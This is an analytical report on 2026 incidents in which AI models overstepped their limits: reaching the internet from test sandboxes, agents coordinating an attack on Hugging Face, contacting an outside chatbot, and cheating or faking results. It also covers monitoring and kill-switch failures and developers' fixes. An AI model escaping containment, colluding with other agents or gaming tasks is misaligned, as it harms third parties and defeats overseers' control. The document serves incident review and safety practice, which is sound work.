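Anthropic believes that sealed environments would have prevented all four incidents. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. A sealed environment would not have prevented that one, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The false assumption in that case was that a model with internet access would stay within its task.

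### A shared contractor as a possible common cause

The same partner built all four of Anthropic's tests, so the partner is a plausible common cause of those incidents. Each test had a configuration error that left internet access open, though perhaps not the same one each time. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by an executive at the security company Mitiga, attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner. If so, each side may have assumed the other had checked the connection, but this is a guess.

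Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents. According to the TechRadar column, there were roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. These details don't establish which assumption failed at Google or Meta, whether anyone had documented or tested it, or what either company changed.

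Irregular, a contractor that tests the security of AI models, is one possible link between developers. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI described incidents involving Irregular and UK AISI as separate from the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also ran the ExploitGym tests in its own research environment, so a contractor's configuration error is not a good explanation for that attack.

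If the Google and Meta incidents both happened in Irregular's tests, investigators would have a reason to look for a shared fault, but the overlap would not prove there was one. If a single contractor ran half of the industry's outside tests, two unrelated incidents in such tests would both involve that contractor a quarter of the time. A network setting copied from one developer's test to the other's, or a checklist that left out the connection check for both, would be much stronger evidence.

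OpenAI and Anthropic both removed safeguards to measure a model's full abilities, which made containment depend more on the sandbox. In experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software can cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A developer can't use every production safeguard in a test of full capability, but it can refuse to start the test until somebody has checked the sandbox. Companies that test this way could make the same mistake even if they have no supplier in common.

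### What the developers changed

The table lists the main assumptions alongside the developers' responses. The entries in the methods column are inferences, because neither company has tested whether these methods would have found the problem.

| Premise | Documented | Tested beforehand | Method that might have reached it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents cannot communicate with one another. | As part of the intended design | Training runs contradicted it from May. | FMEA of every service that agents share | OpenAI removed the shared service from the environment. |
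| OpenAI's agents cannot reach the internet. | As part of the intended design | Apparently through tests of individual controls | A red team with access to the supporting services | OpenAI is adding a second, independent layer of network isolation. |
| The exercises have solutions. | Not known | Not known; OpenAI reported the 198 unsolved exercises afterwards. | A register, with failure by every model as a signpost | OpenAI recommends quality checks on training tasks. |
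| Staff will stop a dangerous run. | Not known | The June alert did not lead to a stop. | A practice shutdown | OpenAI is setting rules for escalation and for who can stop a run. |
| Anthropic's test environment has no internet access. | In the instructions to the model | Not adequately | An independent connection check | Anthropic asks partners to verify this before every evaluation. |

Anthropic also asks partners to confirm that each exercise is solvable and to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new instruction still applies if someone leaves the connection open.

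These changes are at the third level of evidence, but accidents prompted them, not a pre-mortem or a red team. They were also expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI expects staff to pause the run if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert from the monitors is false.

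One of the new safeguards, an automatic "kill switch", soon failed. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training contacted an outside chatbot without permission. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Better monitoring had helped the company notice the problem quickly, but the company still assumed that it could stop the run promptly. A drill on a harmless run might have exposed the fault.

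Eight days later, OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines tell developers to red-team every service a model could access during training and to store records where agents can't alter them. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. The July attack happened during an evaluation, so a safety case for training alone might not have covered it. Such a safety case should have covered the May training runs in which the agents first exchanged messages.

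OpenAI also has a new framework that lets any employee flag a model's behaviour for investigation and ask the company to publish the result, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Such a report in May might have reached the people who restarted the tests in July, although technical staff still decide what to do with each report.

In October, three US agencies issued voluntary guidance that addresses several of the same assumptions. According to the Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advise developers to define each agent's boundaries, red-team the controls, bring in outside auditors, and check that shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents.

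### Hindsight

Once people know how an accident happened, they tend to overestimate how easily someone could have foreseen it. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. It makes a missed assumption look like carelessness and the method that would have caught it look obvious. Reviewers can reduce the bias by asking what people had written down or observed before the accident.

Developers had good reason to expect agents to break the rules of a test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's findings from May, states that at least 16 per cent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating.

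The scale of the July attack was harder to foresee. It surprised even one of the three outside investigators, whose work includes investigating such behaviour, as she describes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. OpenAI could reasonably have been expected to foresee an agent trying to leave its sandbox, especially after May, but it is much less reasonable to say that it should have expected hundreds of agents to organise an attack on another company.

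The decision not to stop the run in June also looks worse now than it may have looked then. Suppose the on-call staff had already seen 99 similar alerts that were false alarms. Letting the run continue would have been harmless 99 times in 100. But if stopping a run loses one day of work and a missed attack loses the equivalent of 1,000 days, then stopping after all 100 alerts loses 100 days and prevents a loss of 1,000 days. A reviewer can use this comparison to judge the staff's rule without knowing how any one alert turned out.

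Hindsight matters least for Anthropic's open connection, because the check was easy and the company's instructions to the model depended on the result. Outside investigators could still establish more about what people knew at the time. Anthropic has agreed to an investigation by METR that will last at least eight weeks and include transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so METR could look for earlier warnings. Most such warnings fell outside the scope of the Hugging Face investigation.

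Researchers could also test the table's claims about methods. They would give several review teams the documents that OpenAI had on 7 July, mixed with documents from test environments where nothing went wrong, without revealing the outcomes. Each team would name the few premises it most wanted checked. If the teams picked the shared service in OpenAI's documents and rarely raised false alarms about the others, that would be some evidence that the method works. A team that objected to every service in every environment would also have caught the problem, but its list would not have helped OpenAI decide what to fix first.
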